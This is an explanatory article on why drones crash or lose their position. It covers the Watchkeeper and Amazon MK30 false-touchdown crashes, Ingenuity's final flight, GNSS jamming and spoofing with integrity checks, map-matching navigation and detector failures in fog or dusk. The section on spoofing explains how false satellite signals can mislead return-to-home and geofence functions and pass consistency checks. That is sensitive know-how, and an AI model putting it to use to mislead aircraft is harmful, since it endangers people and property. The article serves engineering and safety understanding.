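The first Watchkeeper crash happened a year earlier, on 16 October 2014, at West Wales Airport. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, which summarised the Military Aviation Authority's report, the crew of WK031 worried that the wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and cause an unnecessary abort. They disabled the abort triggered by a height discrepancy, then selected the master override. Turbulence near the ground produced a movement that the computer registered as a touchdown. The computer pushed the nose down, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The system reported a landing to the crew, who learned of the crash from a radio call on the tower's frequency.

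Press accounts disagree about the height. FlightGlobal puts the aircraft 10 to 15 ft above the ground, while IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* puts the false touchdown at about 20 m (65 ft). The WK006 inquiry helps explain the difference. If the computer detects a laser fault or disagreement late in the approach while the master override is on, it rejects both altimeters and starts checking for touchdown at 20 m instead of 1 m, to allow for errors in the GPS height. The Defence Safety Authority says a false touchdown within this larger height range led to the loss of WK031. Both press figures fit that account if the computer started checking at 20 m and the dive began at a lower height.

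The two Watchkeepers failed in different ways. In WK006, false readings satisfied the height condition while the aircraft was still 110 m up. In WK031, the software reasonably treated its altimeters as unreliable, but it then relaxed the height condition just where turbulence could be mistaken for a landing. The Army resumed flying in March 2015, and the touchdown test failed again eight months later.

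IBTimes UK reports that the investigators did not blame the WK031 crew for the accident. The manufacturer had given the crew too little information about the override, although the crew also lacked awareness of the weather. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reports that, after the WK006 inquiry, the head of the Defence Safety Authority said Watchkeeper should no longer be considered an "all-weather" aircraft.

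Two more Watchkeepers, WK042 and WK043, crashed in February and March 2017. The defence publication Janes reports that the inquiries found shortfalls in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation, and that investigators believed one of the crashes followed a computer failure that left a backup component not working. The cold-weather shortfalls do not show that false airspeed readings caused either crash. Ice can distort these readings by blocking the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure, but it also adds weight and spoils the shape of a wing.

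Lieutenant General Richard Felton, then head of the authority, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper works. The WK006 logic suggests why that was difficult. Several of its rules look reasonable on their own, and the danger appears only when someone traces a single sensor reading through all of them.

### Amazon's two MK30s at Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software update at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes how an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to an asphalt pad to land. At 217 ft (66 m), the drone cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 ft (56 m). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 km/h, which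 leaves a remote operator almost no chance to notice the problem and restart the motors.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US civil aviation accidents, recorded the case as WPR25LA063. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication "from a recent software update," which led to a loss of engine power. The statement doesn't identify the sensor or any weather that might have affected it.

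Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, gave a fuller explanation, which the technology site Slashdot summarises: faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers, after an update had made the lidars more prone to error in rain. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes the change as an increase in the sensors' sensitivity. That is physically plausible, because a more sensitive lidar accepts weaker reflections and so could mistake light from raindrops just below the drone for light from the ground, much as the Watchkeeper's altimeters did with cloud.

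However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The RecallCheck copy lists the weather as "visual" conditions, but that category depends on visibility and cloud, so it doesn't rule out light rain. A brief shower could have crossed the test range without reaching the nearest weather station, but that is a guess.

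The sources agree that the drones had wrong altitude data after a software change. Rain's role is still disputed, and a final report would normally carry more weight than press accounts of earlier documents. The update could have caused both crashes without rain, since two drones running the same faulty software can fail in the same way within minutes of each other. A spare lidar running the same update might not have prevented this kind of common-cause failure across a fleet.

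Earlier Amazon drones had squat switches, metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon removed them from the MK30. In response to Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, according to Slashdot. The value of such a replacement depends on where it gets its data. If software infers contact from the lidar, one false reading can corrupt both the main measurement and its backup. Using the motors' power consumption or the accelerometers would make the backup more independent, though the Watchkeeper crashes show that accelerations can be misleading too. It is unclear from the reply which method Amazon used or whether it was in place that day, but if it was, it did not prevent the shutdown.

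Amazon paused its experimental flights after the crashes to adjust the software. FLYING reports that the company also suspended commercial deliveries from January to April 2025, but attributed that pause to dust in Arizona that could interfere with altitude sensors. The MK30's height measurement therefore had a confirmed weakness to at least one kind of airborne particle, whatever the weather was in Oregon.

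### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity was a 1.8 kg helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Mars has no satellite navigation, so the helicopter estimated its motion with visual-inertial odometry, which combines pictures from a downward-facing camera with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. A laser altimeter measured its height.

The camera's part in this calculation is simple in principle. The software finds small features on the ground, such as pebbles, and follows them from one picture to the next. Over flat ground, if the camera isn't rotating, the helicopter's horizontal speed v is

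v = h·ω

where h is the height and ω is the angle through which a feature appears to move each second, in radians. At 12 m, a pebble that moves through 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) a second indicates a speed of 1.2 m/s. The method needs features that the software can recognise again, and a slope makes h differ from one part of the picture to another.

On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity took off on Flight 72, a planned short hop. It climbed to about 12 m, hovered and took pictures, then began descending 19 seconds into the flight. Contact ended at about 32 seconds, around the time of touchdown. That December, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory explained that the navigation system was designed for flat ground with plenty of texture, but the helicopter was flying over steep, almost featureless sand ripples. With too few features to follow, the software probably misjudged the helicopter's horizontal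 speed, and the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways. The impact tipped it so abruptly that the rotor blades broke.

This was a distribution shift, though it involved no new kind of weather or broken sensor. Even a sharp picture of the sand could contain almost nothing to track. Accelerometers can make up for this only briefly, because a small bias or a slight error in the estimated tilt makes the speed estimate drift.

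This conclusion is less certain than the one about WK006 because the investigators were on another planet and could not examine the wreckage or a flight recorder. They had only the data sent back before contact ended and photographs taken afterwards. NASA said that several scenarios fitted this evidence and that a lack of surface texture was the most likely explanation.

### Checks that could have prevented the crashes

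A comparison with barometric or GPS height would have prevented the false landing on WK006 and probably the shutdowns of the two MK30s at Pendleton. All three aircraft were more than 50 m above the ground, and a height error that large is easy to recognise. The MK30 case is less certain because the public finding does not include how the drones calculated their altitude. If the update had corrupted a combined estimate instead of one lidar reading, the comparison would have needed a separate height source.

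The same check would have done little to help WK031. The aircraft was already close to the runway, and the software had widened its touchdown window because GPS height might be wrong by several metres. A switch on the main wheels would have been a better test of touchdown. The software could also have required evidence of a landing for longer than 0.1 seconds, since a gust can jolt the aircraft briefly without keeping its weight on the wheels.

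Contact switches can fail too. If one sticks open, the software can't detect a real landing, which is part of the reason Thales removed them. But a delivery drone that detects a landing late only keeps its propellers turning on the pad for a few more seconds, whereas one that detects it early stops its motors in the air and falls. The software could therefore require both a closed switch and a barometric height close to that of the pad before stopping the motors. A switch stuck open would then leave the motors running until an operator intervened, but a false lidar reading would not be enough to end the flight.

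Ingenuity had no second measurement of horizontal speed to compare with the camera's. The software could have counted the features it was tracking and raised its uncertainty when there were too few. That might have revealed the problem, but hovering uses the same speed estimate as landing, so waiting in the air would not have solved it. Landing on ground with more texture would have been safer, if the helicopter could still have reached any.

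The Watchkeeper crashes also show how false alarms can weaken a safety system. Both crews expected the laser altimeters to trigger aborts without good reason, and both switched the protection off. On WK006's first two approaches, the timer aborted the landing without identifying the fault. The crew saw only that the aircraft had aborted two landings, so they used the master override to prevent another abort. A message giving the two heights, 0.3 m by laser and 110 m by air pressure, would have given them a reason to abort the third approach themselves.

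## What happens when satellite navigation or the radio link is jammed?

Radio interference, whether deliberate or accidental, can mislead a drone just as cloud and featureless sand did in those crashes. GNSS satellites orbit roughly 20,000 km above the Earth, and their signals are so faint when they arrive that even a weak transmitter nearby can overpower them.

*Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise. *Spoofing* imitates them, so that the receiver accepts a false signal as real. A jammed receiver usually reports a poor position or none at all, which the autopilot software can detect, whereas a spoofed receiver reports a wrong position that looks normal.

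### A missing position and a false one

Weak jamming makes the satellite position noisier, and strong jamming removes it. Without it, the Kalman filter can only predict the drone's horizontal position, and the uncertainty grows over time. The drone can still keep level with its gyroscopes and accelerometers and hold its height with a barometer, but it can't hold its place over the ground. A multirotor that only stays level soon drifts at about the speed of the wind, so a 5 m/s breeze carries it about 300 m in a minute.

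Jamming satellite navigation also disables two safety functions that compare the drone's position with a stored one: *return-to-home*, which flies the drone back to its take-off point, and the *geofence*, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. If the drone has no other way to navigate, it can only wait for the signal to return or land where it is.

Under spoofing, the return-to-home and geofence functions keep running on wrong data. Suppose a false signal has shifted the drone's estimated position 200 m east of its true position. When the drone returns home, the controller flies it until the estimated position matches the take-off point, so the drone stops 200 m west of that point. On the way, it may cross the western side of its geofence without triggering a response.

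The innovation test helps if the false position appears suddenly, because a jump of 200 m fails any reasonable gate. A false position that moves away slowly can pass, like the slow lidar bias described earlier. Even a sudden jump may be accepted eventually, since autopilots reset to the satellite position after rejecting it for several seconds. The filter can't distinguish a drifting prediction from a false satellite position using the innovations alone.

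Jamming can also cut the radio link between the drone and its operator. An autonomous drone can fly without the link, but the operator can no longer see its status or order it to land. Many autopilots respond to a lost link by returning the drone home. If the jamming also blocks satellite navigation, the drone loses the position it would use to get there.

### The 89 drones lost at Vivid Sydney

On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off for a light show over Cockle Bay in Sydney, part of the Vivid Sydney festival, and 89 were lost. Of these, 83 ended up in the water and six on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge (Cove, 2026, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*). The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026), which is investigating the accident, records no injuries.

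The show's operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off. According to its statement, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the change left some drones with "compromised positional accuracy," and they began failsafe landings. The crew then ordered the rest of the fleet to stop in the air, checked that it was stable and sent the unaffected drones home.

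Skymagic said that the drones responded to a fault as designed and that none left the safety boundary. Their landings were still dangerous. A harbour worker quoted in Clarke (2026), *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*, heard drones "smash onto the cement marina" about 20 m away. A drone with an unreliable position can't safely fly to a better landing site, so it comes down roughly where it is. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the organisers have cleared the area underneath.

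It isn't yet clear what caused the interference. Skymagic later called it "outside interference," Cove reports. The head of Destination NSW, the state tourism agency, told ABC Sydney that nobody had interfered deliberately, according to Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour*. An outside cause would reflect better on Skymagic than a fault in its own equipment, so its account needs independent confirmation. The ATSB has listed the accident under "Datalink - RPAS," meaning the radio link to a remotely piloted aircraft, but this category is not a finding about the cause. The ATSB expects to publish its report in the last quarter of 2026.

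*Real-time kinematic* (RTK) positioning, which drone shows commonly use to keep aircraft a few metres apart, could explain why a problem with a radio link would make positions inaccurate. A ground station at a known location measures the errors in the satellite signals and sends corrections to the drones by radio. With these corrections, a drone can fix its position to within a few centimetres, and without them the error grows to metres. Interference with the corrections would therefore fit both the ATSB's category and Skymagic's statement, even if the satellite signals were fine. The ATSB has not yet reported, so this is only a guess.

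The 89 losses must have had a shared cause, whatever it turns out to be. If each drone had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during a show, a fleet of 1,000 would lose one drone per show on average and would practically never lose 89. The other 900 or so got home, perhaps because the interference was weaker in their part of the formation or because they were further from the accuracy limit that triggers a landing.

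### Checking the satellites against one another

A GNSS receiver can test its own measurements before it passes a position to the autopilot. It has four unknowns to solve for: three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Each satellite supplies one measured distance,

ρ = d + c·b

where d is the true distance to the satellite, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. A clock error of one microsecond adds 300 m to every measured distance, so the receiver can't ignore it.

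Four satellites are just enough to solve for four unknowns, so some position will fit their measurements exactly even if one measurement is wrong. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can detect an error because no single position will fit all five distances. With a sixth, it can usually find the faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether the other five agree. Aviation engineers call this *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*.

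The receiver can also calculate a *protection level*. This is a distance that the position error should not exceed, except with some very small probability chosen in advance. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then in one direction

protection level = K·σ

where K depends on the chosen probability. For a probability of 1 in 10 million, K is about 5.33. If σ is 1.5 m, the protection level is 8 m. The full calculation adds the largest error that one faulty satellite could cause without failing the consistency test.

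The operator compares the protection level with an *alert limit*, the largest error that is safe for the task. If a drone's route has 10 m of clearance on each side, a protection level of 8 m is acceptable. If jamming blocks some satellite signals and σ doubles to 3 m, the protection level rises to 16 m and the drone should stop relying on GNSS for that route. Its reported position may still be correct to within a metre, but the receiver can't verify that.

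This works well against jamming and single faulty satellites. It is much weaker against spoofing, because false signals can be fully consistent with each other and still give a false position. The receiver then calculates a small protection level around the wrong place. Tall buildings cause a milder form of the same problem when they reflect signals from several satellites at once, because the usual calculation assumes that faults are rare and affect one satellite at a time.

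Some other checks target spoofing. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so signals that all arrive from one direction are suspicious, although a receiver needs several antennas to detect this. Galileo also adds a digital signature to its navigation messages, which lets receivers that support it reject forged ones. The signature doesn't stop someone from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them late, and it doesn't prevent jamming.

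### Comparing satellite positions with the drone's own motion

Accelerometers and gyroscopes don't rely on radio signals, so a drone can use them as an independent check on its satellite position. If that position suddenly moves 50 m sideways while the accelerometers register steady flight, the satellite position is almost certainly wrong.

The check weakens with time because the inertial estimate drifts. With the accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² used earlier, the position error grows with the square of time and reaches 90 m after a minute. A satellite position that differs from the inertial estimate by 50 m could by then still be correct.

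Visual-inertial odometry drifts much more slowly because the camera measures motion over the ground directly. Its error grows roughly with the distance flown. For example, a 1% error in the estimated height above the ground makes every measured movement 1% too long or too short, and a heading error of about 0.6 degrees shifts the position sideways by 1% of the distance. This table compares the two methods for a drone flying straight at 15 m/s.

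| Time | Distance flown | Inertial drift, with a bias of 0.05 m/s² | Visual-inertial drift of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 2.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 minute | 900 m | 90 m | 9 m |
| 11 minutes | 10 km | 11 km | 100 m |

After a 10 km flight, the inertial estimate is off by more than 10 km. Visual-inertial odometry is about a hundred times better, but with 1% drift it is still off by 100 m, enough to deliver a parcel to the wrong street. *Lights Out* (Allen and Greeff, 2026) notes that the drift of single-camera systems can exceed 1–3% on flights of a kilometre or more. At 3%, the error after 10 km is 300 m.

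Drift also limits how well odometry can detect spoofing. After 1 km, odometry with 1% drift is off by about 10 m, so a satellite position 100 m from the odometry estimate is probably false. After 10 km, drift alone could account for a 100 m gap. The comparison works best early in a flight, or soon after something else has corrected the odometry.

The drone can get such a correction by recognising a place it has already seen. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026) describes how simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) software builds a map during the flight and, when the drone revisits a place, spreads the accumulated error back over the route. This is of little use on the way to a new address, because the drone never crosses its own path.

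Camera-based navigation is also harder at high altitude. According to the same evaluation, a camera looking straight down from high above the ground sees little *parallax*, the apparent shift between near and distant objects when the camera moves. From 100 m above flat ground, moving 1 m sideways shifts the centre of the picture about as much as tilting the camera by 0.6 degrees. The software has to tell the two apart using gyroscope readings and small differences in the shift across the picture. Fields and forests also tend to have weak or repetitive texture, which makes individual features hard to track.

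*Perception-aware* planning favours routes along which a drone can see more features. *Perception-Aware Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments* (2026) tested this on a real drone in six trials, using motion-capture cameras to measure its true position. The odometry error stayed below 1.1 m and was lower on average in the layout with more features. The flights took place within range of the motion-capture cameras, so they provide little evidence about drift over several kilometres. On a longer route, a detour over textured ground would also use extra battery power.

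### Matching the ground to a stored map

Odometry only slows the growth of the position error. Without satellites, the drone can remove that error only by recognising something whose position is already on a map.

*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek et al., 2025) describes a drone that flew without satellite navigation in a competition at an airbase in Erding, Germany. The task was to fly a 9 km course below 25 m. The organisers banned scouting flights, so the teams had to rely on existing map data.

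The drone used lidar to build a height map of its surroundings, covering a square 30 to 60 m wide. The software compared this with the stored map by matching steep changes in height of more than 5 m, which mostly mark the edges of buildings and trees. Fences and parked cars are too low to count, which is useful because a car may have moved since the mapping flight. Comparing absolute heights would have been unreliable because the barometer was noisy and the lidar couldn't always detect the ground.

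A *particle filter* then combined the matches with the odometry. It keeps many guesses of the drone's position, called particles, and moves each one by the distance and direction that the odometry gives. It gives more weight to guesses where the stored map resembles the lidar scan, then replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones. Sometimes the particles gathered in several places because parts of the map looked alike. The software then took the centre of the largest group as the drone's position.

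Werner and colleagues report these root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, for six competition flights of about 0.9 to 1.4 km.

| Surroundings | Odometry error | Error after map matching |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 53 m | 7 m |
| Urban | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 14 m | 11 m |
| Urban and open field | 9 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 8 m | 9 m |

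Map matching helped most where the odometry had drifted most. On the two flights where odometry was already good, the matched position was 1 or 2 m less accurate. There was no satellite reference during the competition, so the team reconstructed the true routes by hand from recognisable objects, with an accuracy of 0 to 5 m. The 1 or 2 m difference may therefore not be real, but the uncertainty is too small to account for an improvement from 53 to 7 m.

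Two test flights before the competition had satellite positions for comparison. On one, the team deliberately started the position estimate about 32 m from the drone's true position. After the drone had seen some trees, the software corrected the estimate, and the final error was about 4 m. This matters because a drone that detects jamming late may start with a position that is already wrong.

An error of 5 to 13 m is small enough for a drone to get near a marker and then search for it. In the competition flights, the drone found 11 of 13 marker flags this way. That error is too large for dropping a parcel in a small garden, where the drone would need to recognise the delivery point.

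The competition also shows how fragile these systems were in 2025. Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 m. The hardest part was getting reliable odometry. The winner's longest flight covered 1.4 km of the 9 km course, and its flights of more than 1 km ended mainly because of batteries and hardware or software problems. When the vibration damping on the winner's camera and inertial sensors failed, its odometry drift rose sharply. In some places the compass was off by up to 30 degrees, which would put a drone about 52 m from its intended position after 100 m of flight. The map matching could correct this when there were enough buildings and trees nearby.

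Some teams matched camera images to satellite photographs, but Werner and colleagues say this proved highly unreliable at 25 m. At that height, the camera captures walls and the sides of trees, which hardly appear in satellite photographs. The method suits higher flight, where the two views look much more alike. *NGPS* (2026) presents a system for drones flying at 60 to 150 m and above. The MK30 cruises near the lower end of that range and descends far below it to deliver, so it would need another method near the ground, where a position error matters most.

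*NGPS* also limits how much a bad match can corrupt a good estimate. Its filter adjusts the assumed measurement noise, R in the equations given earlier, to the quality of each match, so a doubtful match moves the estimate very little. This reduced the position error by a modest 11% compared with a fixed R. The method depends on the quality score being right, and a row of identical houses could give an excellent match in the wrong place.

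### Night, water, snow and changed ground

At night, an ordinary camera may see too little for either odometry or map matching. Because both methods use the same camera, one may not be able to back up the other.

Allen and Greeff used a thermal camera instead. A thermal image shows heat, so it looks too different from a daytime photograph to compare the two pixel by pixel. Their software labels both the thermal image and the map with classes such as building, road, tree and water. It then tries positions within 30 m of the drone's estimated position and picks the one where the boundaries between classes line up best.

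The typical error was 2.18 m over 6.5 km of night flights at three sites, and 6% of images gave errors above 5 m. At one site, 25 of the 27 large errors occurred in three small areas. In two of them, a large building filled most of the picture, leaving few boundaries to match. In the third, the software had trouble recognising water, so it put the shoreline in the wrong place.

Several details make the 2.18 m figure look better than what a drone would achieve in service.

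- Allen and Greeff calculated the positions after the flights. One update took 0.95 seconds on a graphics card, during which a drone at 15 m/s flies 14 m, so odometry would have to fill the gap.
- The figures are "bias-corrected," which normally means that the researchers removed any constant offset before calculating the error. A drone without satellite navigation couldn't do that.
- The average leaves out a fourth site, where the drone flew at only 50 m. A single class often filled the picture there, so the software had too few boundaries to work with.
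- The day and night flights at each site took place on the same date in June or July. The maps were only hours old, so the tests didn't cover snow or bare trees.

The 30 m search area also limits when the method can help. With drift of 1–3%, odometry can be 30 m off after 1 to 3 km. A drone that flies farther than that without a good match may be outside the search area. If it is, every position the software tries will be wrong. A larger area would solve this, but it would take longer to search and contain more places that look alike.

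Water is difficult for every navigation method that relies on the ground. Open water has no landmarks to match against a map, and odometry can mistake the motion of waves for the motion of the drone. A drone crossing a wide lake without satellite navigation has to rely mainly on its inertial sensors and any shore it can see. Featureless land can be nearly as difficult, as Ingenuity's last flight showed.

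*Snow and seasons* change what the ground looks like. Snow hides paths, road markings and the boundary between a lawn and a driveway. *SWA-PF* (2025) notes that satellite images come from different dates, so a system that compares camera pictures with them has to cope with seasonal differences. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) uses geometric structure instead of stored photographs and doesn't need a compass heading. Building outlines stay largely the same all year, so this method should work better in snow, but it doesn't help over farmland with few buildings.

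According to *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026), construction or a disaster can make a drone's map wrong by changing buildings and terrain after their heights were measured. The stored heights may then not match a newer aerial photograph of the same place, and earlier studies found that poor height data noticeably reduces accuracy in low flight. A drone searching for survivors after an earthquake could therefore have its least reliable map in the areas that most urgently need searching.

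### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian forces both jam satellite navigation and radio links along the front, so drones there face far more interference than in any civil trial. The resulting failure rates are hard to measure because when a drone's video cuts out, its crew may not know whether the cause was jamming, a hill blocking the signal, a broken part or gunfire, and they rarely get the wreck back to check. Estimates of losses to *electronic warfare* (jamming and related methods) therefore depend heavily on how crews classify such cases.

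The people who supply the estimates also have an interest in what they show. Companies that sell jam-resistant drones or jammers benefit if losses to jamming look high. An army may exaggerate its losses to get more equipment or understate them to hide a weakness. Interviews with crews help show which problems are common, but they can't replace a count of every launch and its outcome.

Developers have responded to jamming with machine vision, which can steer a drone over the last stretch to its target after the radio link fails. They and some military users claim large improvements in hit rate, but these claims are hard to interpret without knowing which flights were counted. Suppose crews launch 100 drones and 40 reach the last stretch. If 16 of those hit without machine vision and 32 hit with it, the hit rate doubles, whether it is measured as a share of launches (16% to 32%) or of drones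 that reached the last stretch (40% to 80%). Comparing 16% of launches with 80% of drones that reached the last stretch would make the same improvement look fivefold.

The comparison also has to use similar flights. If crews save the more expensive drones for clear days and easily visible targets, part of the difference comes from the conditions rather than the software. Machine vision doesn't solve the earlier navigation problem, because the drone still has to get close enough for its camera to see the target.

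Jamming and spoofing can also send military drones into countries that aren't fighting. About 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. Polish ministers called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course. Both governments had an interest in their own explanation, because Poland wanted its NATO allies to respond and Belarus is an ally of Russia.

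The number of drones that entered Poland doesn't show whether they were sent there deliberately. Twenty independent navigation faults in one night would be very unlikely, but jamming can affect many drones at once, as interference apparently did in Sydney. The drones' stored routes would be better evidence. Waypoints inside Poland would suggest a deliberate flight, while a drone with all its waypoints in Ukraine had probably gone off course.

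## How much performance is lost in conditions unlike the training data?

Machine vision can guide a drone through jamming only if its software recognises what the camera sees. The software's accuracy can fall sharply under a distribution shift, when conditions differ from the training data because of fog, darkness or an unfamiliar landscape, for example. Networks that have learned to fly have a similar weakness, because most are trained in simulators that leave out part of the real world. The losses vary widely. In tests from 2026, camera noise lowered one navigation system's success rate by about one percentage point, while three detectors found no one in simulated dusk.

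### Why a detector fails in fog, at dusk or in a new place

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The drone's software ignores boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until people in the example images score high and bushes score low. The resulting weights depend on whatever separated people from the background in those images, perhaps the sharp edge of a shoulder or the shadow beside a body. Training doesn't check what score the same person would get with a faint edge and no shadow.

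Fog weakens these differences in a predictable way. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HazyDet*, a collection of hazy drone images, use a standard formula for the brightness I of a pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−β·d)

Here J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the haze and t is the fraction of light that gets through. Haze multiplies the difference in brightness between a person and the grass around them by t. If β is 0.02 per metre, t is 0.37 at 50 m and 0.14 at 100 m. A drone that climbs from 50 to 100 m for a wider view loses more than half of the contrast it had at 50 m, and the person covers a quarter as many pixels.

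Images are noisier at dusk because fewer photons reach each pixel. The number that arrive varies randomly by about the square root of the average, so a pixel that collects an average of 1,000 photons varies by about 32, or 3%. If the light falls to 4.5% of that level, the pixel collects an average of 45 photons and varies by about 7, or 15%. Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't help much, because it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

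Altitude changes the apparent shape of objects as well as their size. A standing person seen from directly above is little more than a head and shoulders. Background features such as crops, roofs and road surfaces differ between countries. A detector trained only on images of cars on grey asphalt may give cars lower confidence scores on red earth, even in perfect light.

### Tests on images taken from drones

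Researchers measure this loss in performance by adding set amounts of simulated weather to test images in which the objects' locations are known, then counting how many objects the detector still finds. The scene stays the same, so any change in the result comes from the simulated weather.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) applied the method to search and rescue. It is a preprint by two high-school students, but they have released their code and results so that others can repeat the tests. They trained three detectors of different designs on two collections of drone images taken in clear daylight, one showing wilderness from high altitude and the other showing actors posing as lost or injured people from lower down. They then tested the detectors on images degraded in nine ways, including smoke, dust, rain, motion blur and low light, each at three strengths. Each detector kept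 the confidence threshold that worked best on clear images, as it would on a real search.

The main measure was *recall*, the share of people that a detector finds. On the lower-altitude images, simulated rain reduced recall by at most 11% of its clear-weather value. With 4.5% of the original light, described in the study as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness, none of the three detectors found anyone in either collection.

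Lowering the threshold would not have helped. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also calculated average precision, a score that covers every possible threshold, and it collapsed too. Retraining with different random starting points gave the same result.

Simulated dusk could be harsher than real dusk, because a real camera compensates for some of the lost light with a longer exposure. The study therefore included 300 real drone images taken at night. The detector found only 2 of the 759 people in them, or 0.3%. Darkness may not explain all of that loss, since the night images came from a different collection and also showed unfamiliar places. Still, the result suggests that the steep drop in simulated dusk was not just a flaw in the simulation.

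The rain result deserves more caution because the benchmark simulates rain streaks and a blurred, darker scene but not drops on the lens, which can hide a small person completely.

Loss of contrast doesn't fully explain the drop in performance. At the highest strength, smoke and dust reduced the images' overall contrast to almost the same level, but one detector had a recall of 0.391 in one and 0.058 in the other. Colour or texture probably mattered, since the simulated dust was brown and grainy while the smoke was a neutral grey. An operator therefore can't tell from how hazy an image looks whether a detector will work.

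The benchmark can't isolate the effect of altitude, because it scales some degradations to the size of the image instead of the size of the people in it. At the highest strength, motion blur smears the high-altitude images across 100 pixels and the smaller low-altitude images across 16. Most people are about the same size in pixels in both collections, so the blur obscures people in the high-altitude images much more.

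On degraded images, the detectors' main failure was missing people entirely. When they did find someone, the box was usually in the right place. Missed detections are dangerous in a search because an operator who sees no boxes may rule out the area. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a missing person is in one field. If a detector with a recall of 0.9 finds nobody there, the chance falls to 9%. With the recall measured on the real night images, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%.

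*HazyDet* provides a larger test of haze, though with vehicles instead of people. It contains about 11,600 drone images with some 383,000 labelled cars, trucks and buses. Most of the haze is synthetic, and the 600 images that show real fog contain only about 5% of the labelled vehicles. In the 200 real images set aside for testing, 94% of the vehicles are cars, so the test is a weak measure of performance on trucks or buses.

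The detector that Feng and colleagues built for the collection estimates the distance to each part of the scene and adjusts its processing to match, because distance affects both how thick the haze is and how small a vehicle appears. On the real fog images, it scored 1.5 percentage points higher in average precision than its closest competitor, a modest gain for a detector designed around haze. Both detectors were compared in fog, so the result doesn't measure how much performance either one loses between clear air and fog.

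Real images of bad weather remain scarce. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes object detection from drones in adverse conditions as underexplored and notes that methods made for ordinary photographs are hard to transfer to aerial ones. Most published accuracy figures for drone detectors therefore apply to good weather.

### From the simulator to the real aircraft

Some drones use a learned *policy*, a network that turns sensor data or the state estimate into flight commands. A policy often learns by trial and error over a very large number of attempts. Most early attempts end in a crash, so training happens in a simulator.

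The simulator never matches reality exactly. It may leave out the drop in battery voltage at full power or the way air from one propeller disturbs another. Its cameras may be too sharp and its state estimate too accurate. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including manoeuvres that rely on these errors. If the simulated motors are 8% stronger than the real ones, the policy may learn to brake for a turn at the last possible moment, and the real drone will overshoot.

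*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's settings during training so that reality falls somewhere within their range. In one practice flight the motors are 10% too weak, and in the next they are 5% too strong, with different lighting and a longer delay. The policy therefore has to learn to fly with all of these settings. Tobin and colleagues published an influential version for camera images in 2017, and Peng and colleagues did the same for a robot's physical behaviour in 2018.

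Training a policy on simulated drones with varied properties has two drawbacks. First, the policy must brake early enough for the weakest simulated motors, so it brakes earlier than necessary on a drone with good motors. Second, the training covers only the variations the engineers chose. If they varied motor strength by up to 15%, the policy was never trained with a cracked propeller that loses 30% of its thrust. Widening every range would cover more faults but make the policy even more cautious.

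### What drone racing has shown

A racing drone flies close to full power, with little thrust in reserve to correct a mistake, so small errors in the simulator used to train it matter a great deal. The best-known result in autonomous drone racing comes from *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), which describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against three champion pilots using only its onboard sensors and computer.

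Swift tracked its motion with visual-inertial odometry and corrected the drift by recognising the gates, whose positions it knew. A small network used the resulting state estimate to choose the thrust and rates of rotation. The policy first learned to race in a simulator. The researchers then flew the real drone while motion-capture cameras recorded its true movement, and they measured two kinds of error:

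- the difference between the drone's state estimate and its true position, velocity and attitude
- the difference between the accelerations in the simulator and those of the real drone

They built a statistical model of each, added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further. This is more precise than domain randomisation because the policy could be trained on errors like those of this particular drone on this track. Odometry drift, for example, builds up, unlike random noise, and may do so mainly in fast turns.

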